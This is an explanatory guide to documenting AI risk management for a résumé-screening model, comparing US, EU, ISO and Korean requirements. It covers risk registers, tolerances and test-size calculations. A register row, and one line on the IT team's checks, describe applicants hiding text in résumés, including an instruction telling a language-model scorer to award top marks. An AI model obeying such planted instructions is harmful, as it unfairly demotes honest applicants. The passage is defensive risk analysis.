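- Safety, security and resilience: the IT team checks whether hidden text in a résumé can raise its score, and recruiters have a way to work if the model fails. Physical safety matters little here, and the policy can say so.
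- Accountability and transparency: a named manager answers for the model, and applicants learn that it scores them.
- Explainability: the employer buys only from vendors that can explain the model both "globally", meaning how it weighs résumés in general, and "locally", meaning why one applicant got a particular score.
- Interpretability: recruiters learn what a score means, for instance whether 70 is a probability or a position in the ranking.
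- Privacy: the vendor receives only the data that the model needs.
- Constitutional rights and federal law: the legal register covers these. The Constitution mainly restrains governments, so for a private employer the federal statutes matter more.

These aims can conflict. An employer that collects no data on race or disability protects applicants' privacy, but then has trouble finding out whether the model disadvantages particular groups. S. 3312 does not address such conflicts. A good policy names the person who resolves them and requires a written reason for each decision.

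The deployer must also explain how its policies and controls follow from its "organizational risk priorities". In practice, the worst risks should get the strictest controls. If the employer worries most that the model marks people down for employment gaps, it might require a manager to sign off every new version before it goes live. If it worries less about badly worded job advertisements, an occasional spot check may be enough. A deployer that lists the same control for every risk probably never set any priorities.

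### The EU quality management system

In Europe the equivalent duty falls on the provider, so it applies to the vendor of the résumé model rather than the employer. Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system, a set of written policies, procedures and instructions for meeting the act. Its thirteen elements include design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, the reporting of serious incidents, and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

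The first element is a strategy for regulatory compliance. It must cover both the conformity assessment, in which a provider establishes before sale that the system meets the rules, and how the provider manages later changes. For a vendor that retrains its model every year, the plan for changes deserves the most work, because retraining that the plan doesn't cover may require a new assessment.

Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical file, links this strategy to the individual system. The provider must list the harmonised standards that it applied in full or in part. If it applied none, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements. The file must also contain a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, a signed statement in which the provider takes sole responsibility for the system's compliance. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that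 the system complies with EU data protection law. Whoever signs for the résumé model is therefore also vouching for its compliance with the GDPR, and should want to see the vendor's own legal register before signing.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard

Many companies will start from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. Both the vendor and the employer could use it, since it applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must then assess its AI risks and how its AI affects people and society, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify each one it leaves out. An outside body can certify the management system, but the certificate covers how the company manages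 AI and doesn't show that any particular model is accurate or fair.

A certificate for the international standard does not settle compliance with European law. In May 2024 the EU's AI Office said that the standard did not fully match the AI Act, according to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote their own. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), compares the two standards and shows no counterpart in the international one for its clause on a strategy for regulatory compliance.

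The draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements and leaves out customers' expectations. The vendor must identify the legal requirements that apply to its systems, review them periodically and assign people to monitor them, in effect keeping a legal register. A specific role must be accountable for overseeing risk management and approving the measures that control risks. The vendor may outsource work, but it remains responsible for the result. CEN-CENELEC also specified that the documentation should be common to all the systems it covers, under version control and written for auditors.

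CEN and CENELEC adopted the finished standard, EN 18286:2026, on July 12, 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14, after the European Commission published an implementing decision in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a standard's substance and cites it in the Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the law. That citation, not publication by the standards bodies, creates the presumption of conformity.

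The presumption of conformity helps a vendor that followed the standard but does not protect it completely. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's analysis, calls the presumption rebuttable. Authorities can still ask questions, but the burden of proof shifts in the vendor's favour.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) oversells the standard by claiming that "This standard changes everything". According to an annex to the 2025 draft, the presumption of conformity would cover most of Article 17, the post-sale monitoring plan, and the basic duty to have a technical file before sale and keep it current. It would cover the risk-management element only if the vendor also used a risk-management system that complies with Article 9. The separate standard for that system isn't finished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on October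 21, 2026, reports that the other harmonised standards were all still in development.

A vendor can therefore gain a presumption that it is well organised, but not yet that it trained its model on suitable data or that the model is accurate enough. Under the draft, a provider chooses how to meet each of the act's seven groups of requirements for the system itself, such as data governance, human oversight and accuracy. It can use harmonised standards, common specifications from the Commission, other standards or its own solutions, but must justify either of the last two with objective evidence. Until more standards are available, the vendor of the résumé model will have to write most of those justifications itself.

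The way Europe produces these standards has also drawn criticism. On November 27, 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request matters to companies and the applicants they screen, since a text drafted in a technical committee can help determine what counts as adequate care in screening.

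### One file for several laws

A company subject to several laws doesn't need a separate policy manual for each. It can keep one file with an index that shows where each requirement is met. A vendor that hosts the résumé model for its customers would have been a deployer under S. 3312 and is a provider in Europe, so its index might look like this:

| Part of the file | S. 3312, section 203(a)(2) | EU AI Act | Draft EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
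|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal register | (A)(i)(I) | Article 17(1)(a) | 4.2, 4.4 | 4.1, 4.2 |
| AI policy | (A)(i)(II) | Article 17(1), opening words | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Controls for the main risks | (A)(i)(IV) | Article 17(1)(g) | 8.1 | 6.1, 8 |
| Responsibilities | Not listed | Article 17(1)(m) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Standards applied | Not listed | Article 17(1)(e), Annex IV | 4.4 | No counterpart |

Legislators have also tried to prevent duplication directly. Section 203(c) of S. 3312 would have required the Secretary of Commerce to treat a company as compliant if it maintained risk-management policies in line with applicable rules or supervisory guidance from a relevant federal agency. The clause is very broad, because the agency's rules need not mention AI and the company would be treated as compliant with the whole section, apparently including the duty to file a report. A bank that followed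 general guidance on managing its financial models might have had no further duties under the section for an AI system that prices loans. The employer in the example would probably have benefited little, since the main federal rules on hiring prohibit discrimination but do not set up a risk-management programme. Section 203(e) would also have let the Secretary create a process for several deployers of one system to file a single report.

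European law lets companies combine their documentation but keeps more of the underlying requirements than section 203(c) does. The provider of a regulated product such as a medical device draws up one technical file covering both the AI Act and the product rules, and can include the AI Act's quality management system in the one that product law already requires. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy most of Article 17 by following the governance rules in EU financial law, but must still meet the AI Act's own requirements on risk management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. This seems a better design than section 203(c), because a bank's existing controls may protect its finances well but do little for a borrower it wrongly rejects.

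The July 2026 amendments simplify documentation duties for small and medium-sized enterprises and for somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The employer also needn't research the model from scratch, because under Article 26 it uses the vendor's instructions to write its data protection impact assessment.

### Policies copied from a template

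Critics can fairly object that a company could download an AI policy and add only its name. S. 3312 would have done little to stop this, because it required deployers to describe their policies but not to attach evidence that anyone followed them. The European draft is stricter about objectives, which must be verifiable where applicable, but its quality policy consists mostly of commitments that any template can supply, including one to meet applicable requirements.

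Copying isn't always a bad sign. A small vendor without a legal department may write a better policy from a good template than from a blank page, and shared wording makes files easier to compare. It matters more whether an outsider could catch the company breaking the policy. Almost no behaviour would clearly contradict "We are committed to fair and transparent hiring". A company could instead require the head of recruitment to sign the test report for each new version of the model before that version ranks applicants. An inspector can check this by picking a version, looking up the date it went live and asking for the signed report.

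The same method works for everyday controls. Suppose the policy requires a recruiter to read every résumé that the parser fails to turn into text. The inspector can compare the parser's error log with the recruiters' notes. If the log contains failures without matching notes, the employer isn't following its policy.

Companies have a reason to keep their policies vague, because a specific promise is more likely than a vague one to become evidence against a company that breaks it. A lawyer who wants to limit the company's liability may therefore remove the details that make a policy useful, unless regulators and customers treat vagueness as a defect.

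## Describing the system and mapping its risks

A company can write its AI policy and legal register once for all of its systems, but it has to describe each system separately. It sets out what the system is and how people use it, then uses that description to identify what could go wrong. It will probably miss risks from anything the description omits. For example, if the file on the résumé-screening model leaves out the parser, nobody is likely to list the ways the parser can harm an applicant.

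### What the description contains

Part (B) of the U.S. Senate committee's list in S. 3312 starts with "how the context was established and understood", so the deployer must describe the setting and report how it learned about it. An employer that copied the vendor's brochure would write that the model supports recruiters. An employer that watched its recruiters for a day would learn that they stop reading once they have enough candidates to interview. That changes which errors matter. Scoring the best applicant five points too low may change nothing, but the same error near the stopping point determines whether anyone reads the application.

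Annex IV of the EU AI Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke marked up, is longer and more technical. The entries for the résumé model are illustrative.

| Subject | S. 3312, part (B) | EU Annex IV, points 1 to 3 | Entry for the résumé model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Targeted uses and goals | Intended purpose | Ranks applicants for office jobs; not for promotions or dismissals |
| Version | Not listed | Version, its relation to earlier ones, software versions | What changed since last year's model; which parser it works with |
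| Structure | Structure and components | How the software components feed into each other | Parser, scoring model, ranking screen |
| Design choices | Not listed | General logic, assumptions about people, what the system optimises for, trade-offs | Predicts which applicants past recruiters would have interviewed |
| Training data | Not listed for the deployer | Origin, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning, "where relevant" | Past applications to the vendor's clients, labelled with recruiters' decisions |
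| Human oversight | Not listed | Measures that let people oversee the system and interpret its output | Recruiters can open any résumé and override its rank |
| Costs and benefits | Both, as expected | Not listed | Fewer hours of reading; some good applicants missed |
| What could go wrong | Risks of each component | Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk | Risk register |

The entry on what the system optimises for is probably the most revealing. A model that predicts whom past recruiters would have interviewed will pick up their habits, including any reluctance to interview people with employment gaps. A reader who knows what the model predicts can anticipate this problem before seeing any test results.

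European providers could usefully adopt the American requirement to map benefits alongside risks. Suppose the vendor finds that its model lowers scores for employment gaps. If nobody can name a benefit of counting gaps, the vendor should stop counting them, even if it does not know how large the risk is.

The description also has to stay current. S. 3312 required a new report if the deployer made a material change to the system's purpose or to the type of data it processed or trained on. Replacing the scoring model with a completely different one that processes the same résumés would apparently not have counted, so the deployer could have left the change unreported until the next annual filing. European providers must keep the technical file up to date. Smaller providers may use a simplified form, which the European Commission has to draw up and outside assessors have to accept.

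### The search that EU law requires

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 9(2) sets out four steps, which the provider repeats throughout the system's life:

- It identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
- It estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in intended use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse".
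- It evaluates other risks that come to light through monitoring after sale.
- It adopts measures against the risks it identified in the first step.

Misuse here means use outside the intended purpose that results from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It doesn't have to be malicious. A manager who uses the résumé score to decide whom to promote is misusing the model, even if they think the score measures talent.

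The second step covers misuse but the first does not, and the measures in the fourth step address only the risks from the first. Other articles require the provider to warn deployers about foreseeable misuse and to design human oversight with misuse in mind, so a provider would have a weak argument that it must estimate the risks of misuse but need not act on them. A sensible provider lists both intended use and misuse from the start.

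Article 9(3) limits the search to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The vendor of the résumé model can warn employers not to stop reading at a fixed rank, so that risk belongs in its file. The vendor can do little about an employer that advertises jobs only to friends of its staff. Under Article 9(9), the provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. This is easy to overlook for a hiring model, although apprenticeships attract applicants aged 16 and 17.

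### South Korea's risk-management plan

Companies in South Korea have needed a risk-management plan for high-impact AI systems since January. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide to the act and its enforcement decree, explains that companies must publish the plan's main points and keep the supporting documents for five years.

A notice from the Ministry of Science and ICT gives the details. In the September 2025 draft, as described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the plan contains written policies, designates responsible people and sets up a process to identify, assess and treat risks from design to retirement. The firm says that in practice this means review by people with technical, legal and ethical expertise, a structured method for finding and ranking hazards, and a way to update controls when the model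 or its use changes. A vendor should check these points against the final notice.

The draft also eased the requirements for companies that build services on someone else's AI. If the developer has already taken the required measures, a company that doesn't substantially change the system's functions may count as having taken them too. A recruitment firm that resells the résumé model unchanged might therefore rely on the vendor's plan, but it probably can't if it retrains the model to score something else.

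The Korean plan is closer to part (A) of S. 3312 than to Annex IV, since it mainly concerns how the company organises the work. Baker Botts' summary mentions no breakdown by component. A vendor that has mapped its risks for Europe could probably reuse most of that map in South Korea, but a plan written only for South Korea might omit much of what a European authority would look for.

### The European draft standard

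CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is a standard, still in draft, meant to show providers how to satisfy Article 9. It divides the identification of risks into four parts. The provider considers the intended purpose, then foreseeable misuse, then the characteristics of the system that affect risk, and finally the hazards and the situations in which they could hurt someone. Because the draft treats misuse as a separate part, a provider that follows it avoids the gap in Article 9(2). The provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

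iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces the definitions, which are useful even before the standard is final. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard. Harm includes damage to health and any interference with a fundamental right, even if the person loses nothing and never finds out. For the résumé model, the hazard might be a scoring rule that lowers scores for employment gaps. The hazardous situation occurs when someone with a gap applies to an employer whose recruiters don't read the whole list. The harm is the rejection of a person who could do the job, and possibly also discrimination. If discrimination counts as interference with a fundamental right, it harms even an applicant the employer would have rejected anyway.

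Product-safety standards have traditionally dealt with injuries. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites an analysis by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found that no other standards for this family of EU product laws have had to integrate fundamental rights.

The draft's progress has been slow:

- The drafting committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation.
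- The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments, began in May 2026. Germany's comment period ran until November 11, as DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) records.
- iTeh Standards lists March 30, 2027 as the expected publication date.

The presumption of conformity would start only once the Commission cited the risk standard. The Commission cited the quality-management standard about three months after its adoption. At the same pace, the vendor of the résumé model would have roughly five months to use the risk standard before the vendor's duties begin on December 2, 2027.

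The vendor doesn't need to wait that long to start. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, after a positive enquiry, the two bodies can skip the final vote and defer comments to the next edition. If they do that here, the published text should be close to the draft. In the meantime, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) relies on international standards such as ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, which offer a method but no legal presumption of conformity. A checklist for AI risk management is also in preparation, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

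### Ways of finding risks

Neither S. 3312 nor Article 9 prescribes a technique for finding risks. Companies commonly use failure analysis, misuse scenarios, consultation and records of past incidents.

Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list how each component could fail, why, with what result, and whether anyone would notice. Applied to the parser, this quickly shows that it may read a two-column résumé straight across, as if it had one column. The method is systematic and fits the phrase "for each system component" in S. 3312. But it is designed to find malfunctions, and a model can harm people while every part works as specified. A scoring model that copies past recruiters' dislike of employment gaps is doing what its engineers trained it to do. The method can also miss combinations of small errors. If the parser drops one job from a résumé, the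 scoring model lowers the score for an employment gap that never existed.

Misuse scenarios start with people's motives. For example, some applicants will try to trick the model to get higher scores, and some recruiters who are short of time will filter out everyone below a certain score. These scenarios can reveal behaviour that a diagram of components doesn't show, but they are limited by what their writers can imagine, and attacks are more interesting to write about than a tired recruiter's shortcuts. A company that involves only its security team will probably list attacks and miss those shortcuts.

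Consultation brings in knowledge that the company doesn't have. A patients' organisation might explain that some of its members leave a gap unexplained because they don't want to reveal a diagnosis, which an engineer might not learn from studying the parser. The draft European standard allows for such "proxies", including advocacy groups and independent experts who represent the people likely to be affected. But most rejected applicants don't know that a model scored them, let alone why it scored them low, so they can't report problems with it. Consultation also achieves little if it happens after the vendor has finished the design.

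Developers can use past incidents to identify risks. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring model that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Anyone building a similar model can check for the same fault. However, records of past incidents don't cover new kinds of failure. Hiring errors also rarely become known, so a lack of complaints is little evidence that a vendor's model is fair.

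A small vendor with limited time would do best to combine component analysis with consultation, because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Reading about past incidents takes so little time that there is no good reason to skip it.

### Three rows of a risk register

The results go in the risk register. These three rows for the résumé model are shown as columns to make them easier to read. Their ratings, owners and treatments are illustrative.

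| Field | Gaps caused by illness | Unusual layouts | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Scoring model | Parser | Parser and scoring model |
| Cause | Model copies recruiters who avoided applicants with gaps | Parser mixes up columns and separates jobs from their dates | Parser passes on text invisible to a human reader, and the model counts it |
| Who is affected | Qualified applicants who have been ill, including disabled people | Qualified applicants whose résumés use columns, tables or text boxes | Honest applicants who drop down the ranking |
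| Harm | Wrongful rejection; possible disability discrimination | Rejection based on a garbled work history | Loss of an interview to someone with an inflated score |
| Type of use | Intended | Intended | Foreseeable misuse |
| Likely to be found by | Consultation | Component analysis | Misuse scenario |
| Severity | High | High | Medium |
| Likelihood | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested |
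| Owner | Vendor's head of data science | Vendor's parser engineer | Vendor's security lead |
| First treatment | Stop the model from using gaps | Send résumés with missing dates to a recruiter | Compare the extracted text with the visible page |

The first two risks have a high severity because someone with a long illness or an unusual résumé may get a low score at every employer that uses the vendor's model. Hidden text has a medium rating because it usually moves each honest applicant down by only a few places. The vendor should still revise that rating if many applicants use hidden text.

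An entry of "unknown until tested" is better than a guess, even though it looks unfinished. If someone types "low" to fill the cell, the next reader may take it for a finding, and the company may never run the test.

The model receives only the dates of employment gaps and has no information about illness. The vendor can't count the affected applicants by searching résumés for "cancer", because many will have left it out. The draft standard treats people as potentially vulnerable because of temporary circumstances, including job loss and changes in health, so this row is relevant to the duty to consider vulnerable groups. The same definition could cover a large share of job applicants.

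The row for layouts should say that the parser garbles the text of two-column résumés, not just "parser fails". The parser records these conversions as successes, so nothing appears in the error log, and the employer's rule that recruiters read whatever the parser couldn't convert is never applied. With the cause described precisely, the owner knows to look for garbled text as well as missing text. The row should also mention that a garbled work history can create a false employment gap, which links it to the first risk.

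The hidden text might be a list of keywords in white letters on a white page or, if the scoring model is a language model, an instruction to give the applicant top marks. The draft standard defines a user as a person who interacts with the system, which arguably includes an applicant who uploads a résumé. A vendor could still argue that applicants aren't users and so can't misuse the system, but the standard also recognises cyber threats as hazards. Some applicants may not know that a template they downloaded contains hidden text. If the vendor decides to reject every résumé that contains it, those applicants need their own row.

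### A bought-in model with unknown training data

Many vendors don't train a model from scratch. Suppose the vendor in the example bought a general-purpose language model from another firm and trained it further on past applications to make its scoring model. The vendor knows where the applications came from but not what data the original model was trained on.

Annex IV requires the vendor to describe any pre-trained systems from third parties and how it used, integrated or modified them. It also requires a description of the training data "where relevant", but doesn't expressly address data the vendor can't find out about. The draft Korean notice was more realistic, requiring companies to explain what they knew about the training data, as far as technically feasible. Model suppliers must by law give their customers some information, but it may not cover what matters for hiring.

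Writing "training data: unknown" isn't enough, because a reader can't tell whether the vendor ever asked. A better entry might read like this (the details are illustrative):

> The scoring model is the June 2026 version of a general-purpose language model from an outside supplier. We trained it further on past applications to our clients. The supplier describes its own training data only as public web pages and licensed text. On August 3 we asked whether the data included résumés or hiring decisions, and the supplier declined to answer. The model may therefore have learned to mark down applicants for employment gaps before we received it.

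The last sentence connects the description to the register by identifying a second possible cause of the first risk. Cleaning the vendor's own data might not remove the problem, so the vendor will have to test the finished model's scores for people with gaps, whatever it knows about the data. The version also matters, because if the supplier can update the model without changing its name, the description may become false even though the vendor has changed nothing.

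A vendor that describes its system honestly may still have a legal problem. Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality requirements for the data used to train high-risk systems. If development involves no model training, those requirements apply only to the test data. A vendor that only wrote instructions for a model it bought could argue that it did no training. The vendor in the example did train the model further, so at least its own applications must meet the requirements. It is less clear whether the vendor must also answer for the supplier's data, so it should record its interpretation in the legal register.

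### Signs of a poor map

A reader can often spot a weak risk map without technical knowledge, most easily by checking whether each row identifies a person who could be harmed. The European Commission's general method for assessing product risks makes identifying the "subject at risk" a separate step, between naming the hazard and describing how it causes harm. A row that reads "algorithmic bias: high" fails this check because it doesn't specify who could lose what. "Reputational damage" is a harm to the company, and the draft European standard is expressly not meant for managing risks to the organisation itself, so such rows belong in a different register.

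Every row should also name the component where the risk arises, so that an engineer knows where to start fixing it. For example, "the parser separates jobs from their dates" is more useful than "the AI may make mistakes." If a risk arises from several components together, the row should list them all but name one owner, or each team may assume that another is dealing with it.

Other signs appear only when someone reads the register as a whole. If every risk involves a malfunction or an attack, the company has probably not considered how its model affects people when it works as designed. If every risk has a treatment, someone may have left out the ones without a solution. If the model is on its third version and the newest entry predates the first version, the company has probably not looked for new risks since launch.

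## Setting a risk tolerance and deriving the effort from it

A finished risk register lists what could go wrong, but the company still has to decide how much work each risk deserves. Under the U.S. Senate committee's text of S. 3312, a deployer would have reported "a methodology to determine the needed level of risk management activities", based on its risk tolerance. This is probably the most uncomfortable item in part (A), because the employer in the example has to decide how many people its model may wrongly reject.

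The employer could have left that number out of the report, because the bill required the methodology but not the tolerance itself, and section 203(d) let deployers omit confidential business information. It could have written that it "applies controls in proportion to risk" and kept its limits private. Outsiders then couldn't have checked whether the effort followed from the method, so anyone using the list as a template should record both the methodology and the tolerance.

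### Appetite, tolerance and acceptable risk

ISO 31073, the international vocabulary of risk management, distinguishes risk appetite from risk tolerance. Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain. Risk tolerance is its readiness to bear residual risk (the risk that remains after treatment) to achieve its objectives. The vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged, has no entry for "acceptable risk". A company determines whether a risk is acceptable by comparing it with criteria, which can come from laws and standards as well as from the company's own aims. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in product standards, ties tolerable risk to the current values of society.

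The employer might state its risk appetite by saying that it uses AI to rank applicants for office jobs but never to choose whom to dismiss. It might state its risk tolerance by saying that it accepts at most 1 wrongful rejection in 1,000 applications. The employer isn't the only one entitled to judge whether that limit is acceptable.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, defines risk tolerance in nearly the same words as ISO but prescribes no level. NIST says organisations should follow their sector's guidelines where these exist and "define reasonable risk tolerance" where they don't. It also concedes that the framework may not yet be much use for reducing harm where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance.

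Under ISO's definition, an "interested party" can also have a risk tolerance, and the term includes anyone affected by a decision, such as a job applicant. S. 3312 refers only to the organisation's tolerance, so the employer would be declaring its readiness to bear a risk that falls mostly on other people. An employer that wrongly rejects an applicant loses one good candidate among many, while the applicant may lose a job.

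### From a limit to a level of effort

The nearest thing to an official method is in the NIST playbook, a set of suggestions that accompanies the framework. A company estimates the impact and likelihood of each harm, combines them into a score, usually by multiplying, and places the score on a scale such as red, amber and green. It uses the same scale for all its AI systems, and the most thorough companies assign every model a level. But the playbook's advice on this point doesn't translate a level into a number of tests or a rank of manager. A company can fill that gap with four steps:

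1. State a limit for each kind of harm.
2. Compare the estimated risk with the limit.
3. Assign the system to a tier that fixes the depth of testing, the independence of the review, the level of sign-off and the frequency of monitoring.
4. Record who accepted the residual risk, and on what evidence.

"Wrongful rejection" needs a definition before it gets a number. The employer has more good applicants than interviews, so it would turn away qualified people even with a perfect model. A workable definition is that an error by the model cost the applicant an interview that a correct ranking would have given them. A limit of 1 in 1,000 then allows 20 wrongful rejections among the 20,000 applications a year. (The limits, tiers and group sizes used here are illustrative.)

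The same limit can look strict or lax depending on how the employer expresses it. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, each applicant has a 0.1% chance of a wrongful rejection, but the employer is almost certain to wrongly reject somebody during the year. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation of risk suits them, and recommend estimating risk under several interpretations. The employer can do this in one line by stating its limit both per application and per year.

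An overall limit can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 applicants have an employment gap caused by illness. If all 20 wrongful rejections fall on them, the employer meets its limit while wrongly rejecting 1 in 20 people in that group. The employer therefore needs a separate limit for each group that the risk register identifies as exposed. Different causes of error, however, have to share the overall limit. If the employer allowed 1 in 1,000 each for employment gaps, garbled layouts and hidden text, it could wrongly reject 60 people a year.

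The second and third steps seem circular, because the employer needs tests to estimate the risk and needs a tier to know how much to test. The employer can avoid this by setting the tier from the severity of the harm alone, then using the estimated likelihood to decide whether the system may go live. Gasiola and colleagues call this order "severity-first" and argue that the AI Act implies it. This order also corrects a weakness of multiplying severity by likelihood, which on five-point scales gives a rare disaster (5 × 1) the same score as a constant nuisance (1 × 5).

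| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result of one error | Inconvenience that someone can easily undo | Loss of a job, loan or similar, if a human reviewer also misses the error | The same loss, with nobody reviewing the case |
| Example | Drafting job advertisements | Score that appears after a recruiter has rated the application | Ranking that determines which applications recruiters read |
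| Limit on errors by the system | None; staff fix errors as they find them | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Depth of testing | Spot checks | At least 299 cases | At least 2,995 cases, plus separate tests for exposed groups |
| Independence of review | A colleague | Someone outside the team that runs the system | Someone who doesn't report to the system's owner |
| Sign-off | Team leader | Head of department | Executive without hiring targets |
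| Monitoring | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |

The looser limit in tier 2 assumes that the human reviewer catches nine errors in ten, which brings the combined rate back to 1 in 1,000. That assumption needs checking, since a tired recruiter may catch far fewer.

The résumé model is in tier 3 as long as recruiters stop reading partway down the ranking. If they rated every application before seeing its score, the model would move to tier 2 and the employer could cut its testing by nine-tenths, but it would have to weigh that saving against the extra reading time. The model may not be used above the limit in any tier. NIST advises that where risks are unacceptable, for instance because severe harms are already occurring, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks.

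ISO defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision", so an overlooked risk doesn't count as accepted. The record should name the person who decided and give the date, the limit, the estimate and the evidence behind it. It should also include an expiry date, because ISO expects organisations to keep monitoring and reviewing accepted risks.

According to a copy of NIST's playbook hosted on myctrl.tools, decisions on whether to go ahead can consider stakeholders' feedback but should stay independent of their financial or reputational interests. The head of recruitment, whose costs fall as soon as the model goes live, should therefore not decide alone, despite owning several rows of the legal register.

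The employer's entry for S. 3312 could then be quite short:

> We assign every AI system to a tier based on the worst harm one error could do to a person. Résumé ranking is in tier 3, and for it we accept no more than 1 wrongful rejection in 1,000 applications, or 20 a year, with separate limits for exposed groups. We set these limits before testing. The chief operating officer, who has no hiring targets, decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the evidence no longer supports a limit, we stop ranking applicants until it does.

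### How many test cases a limit requires

The numbers of test cases in the table come from a short calculation. Suppose the model wrongly rejects applicants at a rate p and the employer tests n applications. The chance that the model makes no error in any of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The employer wants this chance to be at most 5% when p is at the limit, so that a model that bad would rarely pass. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

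n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the employer divides ln(0.05), which is −2.9957, by ln(0.999), which is −0.0010005. The result is 2,994.2, which the employer rounds up to 2,995. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Limit | Wrongful rejections allowed in 20,000 applications | Test cases needed, with no failures | Recruiters' time at five minutes a case |
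|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

A model that passes has met the limit "at 95% confidence", which means that a model at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. It does not mean that the model has a 95% chance of being within the limit.

An employer that tests 100 applications and finds no failures could plausibly still have an error rate of about 3%, or 590 wrongful rejections a year. That figure is the upper confidence bound, which is roughly the highest rate the data haven't ruled out. A cautious employer would use this bound instead of the observed rate of zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that using the observed rate rewards companies for collecting little data, because a company that runs few tests will find few failures.

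The zero-failure test also often fails a model that meets the limit. A model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 cases without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 28,000. The employer can instead plan a larger test that allows some failures. About 4,750 cases with at most one failure, or 6,300 with at most two, would support the same limit. The employer has to choose the plan in advance, because if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, it no longer has 95% confidence. Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act similarly requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand.

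The calculation depends on two assumptions, and hiring data can easily violate both:

- The cases are independent. If the employer produces 2,995 test résumés from 30 templates, it has something closer to 30 cases, because the parser will probably handle every copy of a template in the same way.
- The cases are representative of the people who will actually apply. A vendor that tests on applications to banks learns little about how its model will treat applicants to a hospital.

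Someone also has to label each case correctly. If recruiters mislabel 1 case in 100, they will make ten times as many errors as a model that is exactly at the limit.

Some limits are too strict for an employer to verify. Verifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes more test cases than the employer receives applications in a year. Small groups present the same problem. Even if the employer tested the applications of all 400 people with gaps caused by illness and found no failures, it could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 134 for future applicants like them. The vendor can verify stricter limits by pooling applications from many clients, if the clients' applicants are similar. An employer that can't test a limit should say so in the file and rely more on design, for example by never giving the model the dates of employment gaps.

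### "Judged to be acceptable" in the EU AI Act

Under S. 3312, the employer could have chosen a poor tolerance and still complied, as long as it described its method. South Korea's AI Basic Act and Colorado's SB 26-189 set no numerical limit either. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act also gives no number, but it is more demanding. After the provider's measures, the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole must be "judged to be acceptable". The vendor of the résumé model can still choose 1 in 1,000, but it has to defend that figure, and an authority may reject it.

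The vendor also can't stop work once it meets its own limit. Under the same paragraph, it must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. If a week's work would stop the parser from garbling two-column résumés, the vendor should do that work even if the error rate is already below 1 in 1,000.

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) describes Article 9 of the draft act as a backup. A provider first meets the act's other requirements, on such things as data, human oversight and accuracy, and still has to deal with whatever risk is left.

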